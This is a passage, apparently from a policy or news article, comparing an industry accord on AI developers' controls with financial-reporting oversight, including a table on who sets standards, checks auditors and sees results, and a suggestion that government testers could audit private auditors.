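Clayton expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries", and has pointed to the risk management models used by the SEC and the Federal Reserve. Financial reporting has similar layers, including internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees, but it also has public standards and legal penalties.

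| | A listed company's accounts | A developer's controls under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | A standards board that the SEC recognises | The companies, at regular meetings |
| Who checks the auditor | An oversight board that Congress created in 2002 | The accord names no one |
| Who sees the result | The public | A committee of the company's board |
| What can follow a knowingly false report | Fines or prison | The accord sets no penalty |

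Congress created the oversight board after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose outside auditor had approved misleading accounts. Based on that history, one possible answer to Koepke's question is that government testers could inspect the private auditors' work and repeat a sample of their tests. This would take fewer staff than examining every model directly, but CAISSI would need access to the auditors' reports, which the accord doesn't provide.
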